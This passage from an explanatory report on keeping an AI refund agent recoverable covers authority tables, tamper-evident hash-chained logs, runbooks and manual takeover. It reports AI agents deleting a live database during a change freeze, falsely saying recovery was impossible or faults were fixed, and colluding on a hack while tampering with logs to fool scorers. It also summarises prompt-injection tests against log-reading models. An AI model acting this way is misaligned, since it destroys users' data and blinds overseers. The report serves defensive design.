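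In that design, the software deleted a volume immediately unless the request asked for a delay, and the sample code also lets a later signal override the wait. The shop should therefore ask its provider who can skip the delay. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time. But if the shop's agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the same delay ends at six on Sunday evening, 15 hours before the office opens. A delay on deletion also doesn't prevent overwriting, so an agent could still destroy the records by marking every claim in the database as refused.

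With two-person approval, one person requests a dangerous action and another has to agree. It suits rare actions like deleting a backup but works badly for frequent ones, because someone who approves 60 requests a day will soon stop reading them. It also fails if the second person knows only what the agent wrote in the request. A request to "remove unused staging volume" would have looked harmless to a colleague at PocketOS who didn't check what the volume contained. No single agent can have access to the credentials for both approvals, or it may approve its own request.

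No agent, token or provider can reach an offline copy, such as a disk in a safe, while it stays disconnected. But the copy goes out of date. If the shop makes one every Sunday and loses everything else on a Saturday night, it loses nearly a week of claims, or about 42,000 decisions. Somebody also has to fetch the disk and connect it, which makes it as exposed as any other. If the intruder is still in the system at that point, the shop could lose its last good copy.

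Those measures protect data. Break-glass access is an emergency login that lets operators act when the normal way in is gone, as it was for OpenAI's engineers when they couldn't reach their control planes in December 2024. Using it should set off an alarm that the user can't silence, because it is the most powerful credential the operator has. Storing it in a file that the coding agent can read would repeat the PocketOS token exposure with a more powerful credential. Break-glass access wouldn't have shortened Railway's outage much, because Railway regained its account within minutes and spent the following hours bringing back disks, networks and machines.

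Control over updates is a less obvious form of authority. Whoever can publish new software to both the refund agent and the rules-only mode can break both in one afternoon, even if the two programs use separate logins. The Q Developer case suggests how an outsider could do this. The shop could require a different person to publish changes to the rules-only mode, from a different system, some days after the agent gets them. But the delay would make security fixes reach the fallback late, and it can't remove a fault that both programs already contain.

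### An authority table for the refund system

The shop can find out where it shares authority by listing, for each part of the system, who can alter it, delete it, switch it off or restore it. When the shop first tries this, the platform administrator's name is in nearly every cell. The coding agent runs under that administrator's account, so it belongs in all of those cells as well. The shop then moves the rules-only mode, the copies and the log to another provider under the backup administrator, gives the coding agent an account limited to staging, and arrives at this:

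| Part | Alter | Delete | Switch off | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Platform administrator, with a colleague's approval | Platform administrator | Any duty manager | Platform administrator and a duty manager |
| Agent's access to payments | Finance manager | Finance manager | Any duty manager | Finance manager and a duty manager |
| Claims database | Refund agent and employees, one claim at a time; platform administrator | Platform administrator, after 48 hours | Platform administrator | Platform administrator, from a copy that the backup administrator supplies |
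| Rules-only mode | Backup administrator and finance manager together | Backup administrator, after 48 hours | Any duty manager | Backup administrator |
| Midnight copies | Nobody for 30 days | Nobody for 30 days, then the backup administrator | Backup administrator, by stopping new copies | Backup administrator, into an empty database |
| Weekly offline disk | Nobody while it is in the safe | Either keyholder | Either keyholder, by skipping a week | Both keyholders |
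| Log | Nobody; software can only add entries | Backup administrator, after a year | Backup administrator | Backup administrator |

To test the table, the shop takes one name at a time and assumes that person's account is used to do as much damage as possible. The platform administrator's account could break the refund agent and fill the database with nonsense. The rules-only mode would still work, and the shop would lose at most a day of records, some of which it could rebuild from the log. The backup administrator's account could disable the rules-only mode and stop the copies, but the agent would keep deciding claims.

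The same test applies to the providers, although they have no column. If the agent's provider suspends the shop, the shop loses the agent and the database but keeps the copies stored elsewhere. If both providers fail, it is left with the disk in the safe and whatever information its payments company can provide. Crane had to begin from roughly the same position.

A duty manager can switch off the agent without help but needs a second person to restart it, because a mistaken shutdown makes customers wait, while restarting a compromised agent could cost a great deal of money. Restoring the database also takes two people, because loading last night's copy over a working database would erase today's decisions. For the same reason, the backup administrator first restores the copy into an empty database, where employees can check the result before anyone relies on it.

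If the shop adds a recovery agent, it can use the table to decide what that agent may do. The recovery agent would need to switch off the refund agent and perhaps start a restoration into an empty database, neither of which destroys anything. It shouldn't need to delete anything. If it concludes that an environment should be deleted and rebuilt, as Kiro reportedly did, it can propose this to a person. Running the recovery agent under the platform administrator's account would be quicker to set up, but would let it damage the database it was supposed to help repair.

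### The cost of separation

Each of these controls also makes it harder for the right people to recover the system. Suppose the shop must restore its database at three in the morning, and anyone it calls has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes. If one person can authorise the restoration, it can start within that time 90% of the time. If two named people must agree, that falls to 81%. The shop can do better by naming three people and letting any two of them approve, which works 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). But an intruder then has three people to try to deceive, and a shop with only two engineers can't use this arrangement.

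More accounts also mean more credentials to guard. If each administrator account has a 0.5% chance a year of misuse, adding a second raises the shop's chance of an incident from 0.5% to about 1%. But if the two accounts are independent, the chance of losing both the system and its backup this way falls from one in 200 to one in 40,000. If both passwords are in one password manager, and an intruder has a 0.1% chance a year of opening it, the chance of losing both is about one in 1,000. That is a fifth of the risk with a single account, but about 40 times the risk with two independent accounts.

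People tend to undo separation that slows them down. Abdelwahab says that at Railway the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required, and PocketOS ended up with one of these tokens. At the shop, the two administrators may start sharing logins in August so that each can cover the other's holiday. Either login could then destroy the database and, in time, its copies, even though every name in the table would still be correct on paper.

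A small operator may therefore do better to maintain two separations than to set up seven that its staff work around. For the refund shop, the first would probably be a copy with another provider, under a login that no agent can read, since that would have limited the loss in both the PocketOS and the UniSuper cases. The second could be a delay on deletion that lasts longer than a weekend. With both in place, the duty manager could still switch off the agent at any hour without asking anyone.

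## Can people read the logs and follow the runbook without the AI?

After the duty manager switches off the refund agent, employees use the log to find refunds the agent paid wrongly and the runbook to process new claims. An AI, possibly the refund agent itself, may have written or summarised both.

### Events, explanations and summaries

Suppose a customer complains that the refund for claim 4473 went to someone else's card. An employee finds three records of the payment. The payment system's log contains a request from the AI agent's account at 14:02 to send £900 to a card ending in 0921. The agent wrote in its notes, "Return verified, refunded to original card." In its daily report, another AI model wrote that the agent had handled 6,000 claims without irregularities.

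The payment entry is strong evidence that the request came from the agent's account and that the money went to that card. It doesn't show why the agent chose the card, or whether a thief was using the account. The agent's note proves only that the model produced that sentence, but it is still a useful lead because the employee can look up the original card in the order history. The daily report is no more reliable than the second model's input. If that input was only the agent's notes, the report will have repeated the mistake.

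Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that the ordinary code around a model should write the record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The code should store the record where the agent can't change it. Each entry in their design includes the time, who acted, which approval they used and where each input came from. The paper cites a study that replayed the logs of earlier agent runs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included times. With such a log, the shop couldn't tell whether the agent had paid a claim before or after a manager refused it.

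### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, an AI coding agent wrongly told a user that he could not restore a database it had deleted. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin said it had told him it had destroyed every version of the database. He then tried the rollback, and it worked.

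The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described the rollback feature as covering database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim against a document the agent hadn't written. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him. The agent may have invented its answer or lacked information about the feature, but the remedy in both cases is to check the documentation.

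The agents in the *Incident-Arena* tests made the opposite mistake, reporting that a fault was fixed when it was still recurring. That leaves the fault in place, but a false report that recovery is impossible can be worse, because the operator may start rebuilding by hand and overwrite data that a rollback would have restored. The shop's runbook should therefore list every data backup and explain how to restore one into an empty database, so that nobody has to ask the agent what can be recovered.

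### A log that reveals tampering

An agent may also try to change the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. They used an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board and that they tried to trick the program scoring their work, partly by tampering with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

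Hash chaining makes this kind of tampering easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and even a small change produces a different one. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its text and that earlier hash. Four entries from the refund log might look like this, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

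| Entry | Event | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 4471, paid £38 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Claim 4472, refused | 7c1e | b80d |
| 3 | Claim 4473, paid £900 | b80d | 3fa2 |
| 4 | Claim 4474, paid £25 | 3fa2 | e954 |

Suppose a thief changes the £900 in entry 3 to £90. The hash of entry 3 becomes, say, 51c6, but entry 4 still contains 3fa2, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that they don't match. If the thief deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 still contains b80d, which matches no remaining entry. Swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

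But a thief who can write to the log can also recalculate the hashes. After changing entry 3, the thief puts its new hash, 51c6, into entry 4 and updates entry 4's own hash to 0d77. The hashes now match even though the log is false. Deleting entries 3 and 4 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

The shop can detect both changes if it keeps the latest hash somewhere else. Suppose the log software sends entry 4's hash, e954, to the finance manager at 14:05. If entry 4 later has the hash 0d77, or no longer exists, someone has changed the log. The copy stays useful as the log grows, because adding entries should not change entry 4's hash. This only works if nobody who can write to the log can also change the finance manager's copy.

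He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, built a log of this kind that also uses digital signatures. In 500 trials, they altered, removed or cut off stored records, and their software detected every change. The hashes and signatures added less than one byte per record. Their system sends the latest hash to separate storage every 1,024 records, and it can't detect the loss of entries added since the last hash was sent. At one record per claim, the shop would take about four hours to reach 1,024, so a thief could remove up to about 1,000 decisions unnoticed. Sending the hash every ten minutes would reduce that to about 40.

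Hash chaining protects an entry only after the software has written it. If the software records £90 when the payment system sends £900, the chain preserves the wrong amount. If someone pays a refund through a tool that doesn't write to the log, the chain stays unbroken because the refund has no entry. He and Yu exclude both problems from their guarantee, along with stolen signing keys. The shop can look for such errors by comparing its log with the payment company's statement. The four entries above contain three payments totalling £963, so a fourth payment on the statement, or a different total, would reveal a problem.

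Employees also need to know what a gap in the log means. If the log contains no claims between 3:00 and 3:20 in the morning, the agent may have been idle, or about 80 entries may be missing. The researchers He and Yu number their records so that software can tell these cases apart. AI agents blamed a healthy service in 26.7% of 60 tests with ordinary logs, sometimes because they mistook lost entries for a failure, but never did so with the numbered log. In 30 further trials, the researchers deliberately dropped data, and the software warned each time that the record was incomplete.

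The log format that He and Yu designed for AI agents is hard for people to read. One sample record uses 18 bytes of code to show that a payments service has degraded and only one of its three copies is ready. Software can turn such a record into a sentence with either a fixed template or a language model. A company using this format would need to keep the fixed template with the log so that its employees could read the log without an AI.

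### Entries that mislead the reader

Some of the text in a genuine log comes from outsiders. The refund log contains customers' messages and the names of the photos they upload, and customers can write anything in both. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that cloud providers also record file names and some other details exactly as the sender wrote them. A repair agent that reads this text may follow instructions hidden in it or believe a false account of the fault. An employee may also believe a false account, but is unlikely to follow the hidden instructions.

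*Poisoning the Watchtower*, a 2026 study of AI systems that analyse security logs, tested several defences against misleading text. When the model had only basic instructions, the text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. A more structured prompt reduced this to 17.3%, cleaning the text first to 13.2%, and restricting the form of the model's answer to 11.8%. These defences help, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 11.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 72% of the time. The tests included GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may perform differently.

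He and Yu instead kept outsiders' text in separate files, which the agent could open if it needed them. Misleading text succeeded in 39 of 50 trials with ordinary text logs, 31 of 50 with more structured logs, and none of 50 with the separate files. In 48 of those last 50 trials, the agent diagnosed the fault without opening the files. This is good evidence for keeping the text away from the agent, but the other two trials are too few to show much about what happens when the agent reads it. He and Yu also tested their own system, on models from 2024.

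Manivannan and Alharthi recommend marking which fields the provider generates and which an outsider can write. Software would then link related events using only the provider's fields, and would shorten and label the rest before a model reads it. Their prototype links events this way but doesn't implement the other protections. Marking would also help the shop's employees, because someone who sees that a payment time came from the payment system and that "parcel returned Tuesday" came from the customer knows which one to check.

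*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes comparing several signals, such as measurements, logs and the paths of individual requests, before an agent acts. This is still a proposal, and the survey warns that related sensors can give the same wrong reading. For example, the shop's dashboard and its daily report may both take their totals from the same log, so the payment company's total would be a better check.

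### When there is too much to read

The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's account of METR's report. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours to read them, or nearly 15 working weeks. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the report, says three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. Even if all three had read for eight hours on each of those days, at that pace they would have finished only about a quarter of the messages.

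The shop would have a similar problem. If the agent misreads the returns policy for two weeks, employees would have 84,000 decisions to check, which would take 2,800 hours at two minutes each. An AI model could sort the decisions overnight and list those that look wrong, so refusing to use one could leave customers waiting months for a correction.

But a summary can't replace the records it summarises. He and Yu prove that if two different logs produce the same summary, the summary can't answer any question whose answer depends on the difference between them. Suppose a report gives only the number of claims paid and refused. It would be the same whether claim 4473 went to the right card or the wrong one, so an employee who had only the report couldn't tell which had happened. A longer report would answer more questions, but it still couldn't answer those that depend on what it leaves out.

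An AI may also misread the records. *Diviner* (2026) reports that an AI system for investigating faults in large computing infrastructure found the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations and a useful direction in 60%. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that diagnostic agents routinely skip or misread evidence. Even correct diagnoses may lack support in the records. In OpenRCA 2.0, a test cited in *DataTrace* (2026), the evidence didn't support a large share of them. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that if a report template has ten fields and a model has evidence for six, the model will fill in all ten in the same confident tone.

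An AI index, a list that helps people find the relevant records, avoids much of this danger if each item links to the original entry. An employee can then open the entry for claim 4473 and check the card number. The index should leave a field blank when it has no entry to cite, and it should not be able to change the log or authorise a repair. Similarly, every summary in He and Yu's system cites its source records and cannot alter them or approve an action.

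Employees who follow the links can only find false alarms. To find out what the index missed, they have to read some of the records it didn't select. Suppose it selects 1,500 of the 84,000 decisions, and employees check 300 of the others at random. If none of the 300 involves the misread clause, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest do, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This check takes ten hours, and the index could still have missed about 800 mistakes. Checking 3,000 and finding none would lower that number to about 80 but take 100 hours. The shop has to keep the records to be able to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

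Once employees can no longer work without the index, it has replaced the log. This can happen even if nobody deletes anything, for example because a chatbot is the only way to search the log, or because the last person who understood the field names has left. The risk is greater if the index uses the same model as the refund agent, since it may overlook the same mistakes the agent did.

The shop can use ordinary search instead. If the new wording concerns opened electronics, an employee can list every electronics claim since the policy changed. That might return 4,000 claims, which five people could check in under a week. This works without AI, but only if the log stores the product category and the date in separate fields rather than in a paragraph of text.

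### What a runbook must contain

The log helps employees find past mistakes, but they also need to know what to do next. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* lists what a runbook should contain for emergencies when agents have failed: the conditions for using it, step-by-step instructions for doing the work by hand, the credentials staff need, the people to call and their substitutes, how long the work should take, and the conditions for going back to automation.

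A runbook should say when to use it, so that staff don't have to debate this during an emergency. One of AWS's example conditions is an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That would detect a refund agent that starts crashing, but not a misread policy that affects 2% of claims, so the shop also needs a condition based on employees' checks of the agent's decisions.

According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous mistake is keeping the runbook on the agents' own infrastructure. AWS recommends storing it in an independent location and giving the people on call offline copies. At the shop, a printed copy and a file on an emergency laptop would do. These copies shouldn't contain passwords, because anyone who found a copy could use them. They should list where the emergency credentials are and who can get them.

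Offline copies also go out of date, so each needs a date and someone responsible for replacing it. Following the runbook shouldn't require knowledge that only one colleague has. A step such as "restart the usual service" may be clear only to the engineer who wrote it. AWS recommends writing documentation that doesn't assume expertise and training employees in each other's procedures.

### Runbooks that an AI keeps up to date

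Writing all this down takes time, and people tend to postpone it when busy. An AI model could compare the runbook with what fixed each incident and draft the missing steps. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tested this at AWS for 17 weeks. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a team of eight engineers who ran an online data-reporting service and took turns on call.

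For the first eight weeks, the agent read every new ticket, checked the runbook and posted an analysis, usually within about half a minute. For the remaining nine weeks, it also went back to each ticket after engineers had closed it, compared its first analysis with the actual solution and suggested changes to the runbook. People decided whether to adopt the suggestions, and a colleague reviewed each change.

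The engineers liked the system, but D'Antonio and Xie's figures don't clearly support their report that engineers resolved tickets faster. Automatic alarms took an average of 4.2 days to resolve in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. Engineers also made fewer runbook updates per ticket after the agent began suggesting changes, with 28 updates for 77 tickets in the first phase and 21 for 155 in the second. The paper gives the total number of updates as 28, but its tables add up to 49. The team had more tickets in the second phase, and the study had no comparison group without the agent, so it can't show whether the agent helped or harmed. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that their measurements aren't conclusive.

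The runbook grew by a third, from 61,392 words to 81,858. A rough measure of how specific its wording was fell slightly, from 0.579 to 0.569, though D'Antonio and Xie caution against reading much into the drop. They also warn that AI suggestions could bloat runbooks and leave outdated advice in place. They had not built anything to remove old material, and they didn't test whether engineers could follow the runbook without the agent.

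Reviewers did catch errors. One rejected the agent's suggestion to check a log file that didn't exist for that service. But reviewing each change separately doesn't ensure that the staff understand the whole runbook. If two of the eight engineers see each update, the average engineer has seen about 12 of the 49 and may first read the rest during an outage. With almost three updates a week, a monthly printout would also be about 12 changes behind when it was replaced.

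Rewriting can remove important conditions too. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which software that shortened agents' working history kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. They also describe a study of agents' long-term memory in which 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Neither tested runbooks, but the same thing could easily happen to them. If an engineer writes that restarting the claims database is safe when no payments are in progress, an AI may shorten this to "restarting the claims database is safe". A reviewer reading the tidier sentence may not notice that the condition is missing.

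D'Antonio and Xie recommend that engineers have every ability the agent has, and that the runbook be able to describe each one. This would prevent steps that only an agent can carry out. They also advise against letting the agent read its own earlier suggestions, because it may treat its mistakes as confirmation. Before adopting an AI-written step, the shop could require an employee who hasn't seen the draft to explain what the step does and when it would be wrong to use it.

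### Rewriting one step

Suppose the shop's AI has drafted this step for a night when the refund agent starts paying every claim:

*If the anomaly persists, ask the assistant to reroute intake to the deterministic path and confirm that claims are healthy.*

An employee can't follow it if the assistant is down. Even if it is working, the employee may not know that the "deterministic path" is the rules-only mode, how long an anomaly has to persist, or what a healthy claim looks like. A usable version covers the points on AWS's list:

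| Part of the step | Instruction |
|---|---|
| When to use it | Payments have exceeded £10,000 an hour for ten minutes, or the finance manager asks for it. Any duty manager can decide alone. |
| What you need | The emergency laptop and its mobile connection. The login is in the sealed envelope in the office safe. |
| What to do | Switch off the agent's access to payments (page 2). Open "Claims routing" from the laptop's home screen. Under "New claims go to", choose "Rules only" and press Save. Write down the time. |
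| How to check it | Submit the two test claims on page 3. The £5 claim should show "Paid by rules" and the £500 claim "Held for staff". |
| How long it takes | Ten minutes. |
| If it doesn't work | Choose "Staff queue" instead. Call the backup administrator, then the finance manager. Their numbers are on the back page. |
| When to go back | Only when the platform administrator has found the fault, staff have checked 100 of the agent's new decisions, and the finance manager and a duty manager both agree. |

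The two test claims are needed because a "Saved" message confirms only that the page accepted the change. The small claim shows that the rules still allow payment, and the large one shows that they still hold the claims they should. The shop also needs to mark both as tests in the log, or whoever investigates the incident may count them as real refunds.

The new version is several times as long as the old one. If the shop wrote every procedure in this much detail, the runbook could become too long to search quickly in an emergency. AWS advises operators to rank their processes by how much harm an agent failure would do and to write runbooks for the highest-ranked ones first. For the shop, those would probably be stopping payments, redirecting new claims and restoring the database.

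## Can people take over the work by hand?

The last resort in the shop's runbook is to send claims to a staff queue. When that happens, some employees may not have decided a claim for a year, and 250 claims will be arriving every hour.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why taking over by hand is harder than it sounds. In the process plants and aircraft cockpits she wrote about, designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and stepping in when something goes wrong. People therefore lose the easy, everyday work that gave them practice for the hard part.

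Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since operators learn how the plant behaves by acting and seeing the result. Operators who haven't been running the plant also lack an up-to-date picture of it, and if they have to take over suddenly, they have no time to form one. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing.

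Watching the machine doesn't make up for the lost practice. According to the studies she cites, even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The problem may stay hidden at first, because the original supervisors of an automated system usually learned the work by hand. At the shop, these are the employees who decided claims before the shop used the agent. Their successors will only have watched the agent decide claims. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene.

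### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested part of this argument on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with the autopilot off and without the display that tells pilots how to steer. Yet the pilots had lost little of their hand-flying skill. When they flew an arrival without either aid, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses.

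The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven misplaced the point where they had to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot avoided all the errors the researchers recorded.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made the pilot's altimeter lag. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots let the aircraft approach a stall, and half the group set off the stall warning at least four times.

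This fits Bainbridge's argument about knowledge and diagnosis better than her argument about physical skill. Casner and colleagues couldn't prove a decline, because they had no earlier results for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept practising. They had also told the copilot not to point out problems, though a real copilot would. If the shop's employees are similar, they will remember how to open a claim and send a payment, but they will find it harder to remember which evidence to look for next or to notice that a warehouse record can't be right.

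### Does using AI weaken skill?

Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence about AI, because some doctors use software that marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after, when it was used for only some examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

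A loss of a fifth in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved earlier without it. The software may have only partly made up for lost skill, or the patients and working conditions may have been different.

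Later studies didn't find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, though a fall to about 23% is within the statistical uncertainty. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI and showed no clear gain or loss afterwards, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

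Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one Japanese centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the software. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors at the centre found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it, and suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. This finding concerns performance with AI, but it is a reason not to judge skill by one overall detection figure.

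These doctors all still did the examinations themselves, while software marked areas on the screen. The shop's agent decides every claim, so the shop's employees lose far more practice than the doctors did, and the reassuring results from Norway and Japan may not apply to them.

Experiments on the general public show that help from AI can affect performance almost immediately. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some people an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the second experiment, which analyzed 585 people, those given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the rest. People who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use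 the assistant, so the difference between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between their members.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments don't by themselves show a lasting loss of skill. It also cites a 2024 study that detected no later decline. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu tested people on logic puzzles and found that predictions based on how well people did with AI overestimated how well they did after losing it. The shop therefore can't estimate the capacity of its staff queue from how quickly employees work with the agent's help.

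Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The shop could have each of 20 employees decide ten claims a day without seeing the agent's answer. An employee who decides 50 claims in an eight-hour day spends 9.6 minutes on each, so this practice would use 32 staff hours a day, or four full-time employees. It would also produce 200 independent decisions a day to compare with the agent's. If the agent started misreading 2% of claims, the comparison would include about four misread claims a day.

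Practicing on ten claims a week would cost a fifth as much, but no study shows how much practice is enough. Google's engineers oppose artificially preserving manual skills, so they would probably object to either amount of practice. Their objection is partly justified here, because even perfectly trained employees couldn't keep up with the agent.

### Twenty people and 6,000 claims

Suppose the shop has 20 trained people on duty seven days a week, which takes 28 employees working five days each. At 50 claims per person, they decide 1,000 of the 6,000 claims that arrive each day, and the backlog grows by 5,000. If the rules-only mode is working and decides 40% of claims, the backlog grows by 2,600.

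| Length of outage | Backlog if nobody decides claims | Backlog with the staff queue | Backlog with the staff queue and rules-only mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| 3 days | 18,000 | 15,000 | 7,800 |
| 7 days | 42,000 | 35,000 | 18,200 |
| 14 days | 84,000 | 70,000 | 36,400 |

If the agent can decide 9,000 claims a day when it returns, it can handle the 6,000 new ones and 3,000 from the backlog, so clearing the 15,000 claims left by a three-day outage takes another five days. If the shop pays for only enough capacity to handle the 6,000 new claims, the agent will never catch up. Longer shifts during the outage hardly help, since 25% more work from each employee still leaves 4,750 claims undecided every day. Keeping up by hand would take 120 people on duty.

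If the shop promises a decision within 14 days and employees take the oldest claims first, every decision after day 16.8 will be late. By then, employees have decided 16,800 claims, which is everything that arrived in the first 2.8 days, and the next claim in the queue is already 14 days old. Adding the rules-only mode roughly halves the backlog, but decisions on the claims it can't handle still start running late on day 19.

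Staff also use scarce time better if they rank claims by harm per minute of work than if they take the oldest first. The score is the estimated harm from a day's delay divided by the minutes the claim needs. If a customer is waiting for £900 and the evidence is clear, a day's delay might do £2 of harm and the decision might take five minutes, which gives £0.40 a minute. A disputed £900 claim with the same harm that needs 40 minutes scores £0.05. A claim for a £15 T-shirt, with £0.10 of harm and five minutes of work, scores £0.02. A claim that will incur a £20 bank penalty tomorrow and takes ten minutes scores £2, so it goes first.

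Suppose each day's claims include 200 with bank deadlines and 600 others above £200. If these take the average time, employees can decide all 800 and have time for 200 of the remaining 5,200. In a three-day outage, they would shorten the backlog by only a sixth, but they would decide every claim with a bank deadline and every large claim. The shop should tell the other customers on the first day that they will have to wait. It will break its 14-day promise first to those at the bottom of the list, and it can't solve this by moving old claims to the top, because 5,000 more reach that age every day.

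The same employees may also have to check the agent's past work for mistakes. If the agent has been misreading the policy for two weeks, the 2,800 hours of checking would occupy all 20 people for 17 and a half days. The shop has to decide how many of them check past claims and how many handle new ones.

### What people need besides skill

In March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay. It switched many plants to manual operation, with some employees working from printed orders, while it restored its systems from data backups. A week later, Norsk Hydro said most of its division for shaped aluminium products was running at 70 to 80% of normal output, but the division's building-systems unit was almost at a standstill.

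Norsk Hydro maintained far more than the sixth of normal output that the shop's employees can manage. This is probably because its presses could still shape metal, so people mainly had to replace the planning and control around them, whereas the shop's work consists of the decisions its agent makes. Norsk Hydro also wasn't replacing an AI system, so its recovery is weak evidence of whether people can take over from one.

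Employees need current information to decide claims. When the agent stops, it may have 900 claims half finished, including some where it has asked for a photo and the reply will go to its own inbox. Without a list of these, employees will ask customers for the same photo again or refuse a claim because the evidence seems to be missing. The shop could export a plain list of every open claim and its state each hour to a place the agent doesn't control. Bainbridge suggests permanently wired displays of the main information for a similar purpose, because operators used to computer-generated displays may struggle when they lose them in an emergency.

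Employees also need the authority to do what the plan assigns them. If they can pay only up to £200 alone and the finance manager has to approve anything larger, the 600 large claims a day would take the manager 30 hours to approve at three minutes each. The shop has to arrange for four approvers or a higher limit before the outage.

People can take over the work by hand only if their tools don't depend on the primary AI agent. A staff queue that looks independent may still rely on the agent's software to sort incoming messages or convert photographed receipts into text. One way to check is to block the agent's account during a quiet hour and see whether employees can take a new claim from arrival to payment.

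Handing the work back to the agent can also go wrong. Suppose employees pay 2,000 claims during a three-day outage and record them in a spreadsheet. If 5% of these never reach the claims database, the agent may pay 100 customers twice. Each claim should therefore have one owner at a time. The agent should receive the backlog only after employees finish the claims they have opened and someone compares their records with the payment company's statement.

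The Australian Signals Directorate's principles for industrial plants, published in December 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies, recommend setting thresholds in advance for switching to a non-AI system. These thresholds also help with authority, because nobody has to argue for the switch when it is needed. The principles also recommend keeping operators trained by involving them in decisions. The pilots' results suggest that operators have to think through the decisions themselves, since watching a computer navigate didn't keep the pilots good at navigating.

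An organization can go back to a non-AI system only if it still has one. A plant that added AI to its conventional controls may still have those controls in place, but a claims office may have retired its old software the month after it started using an AI agent.

### When manual mode is automatic

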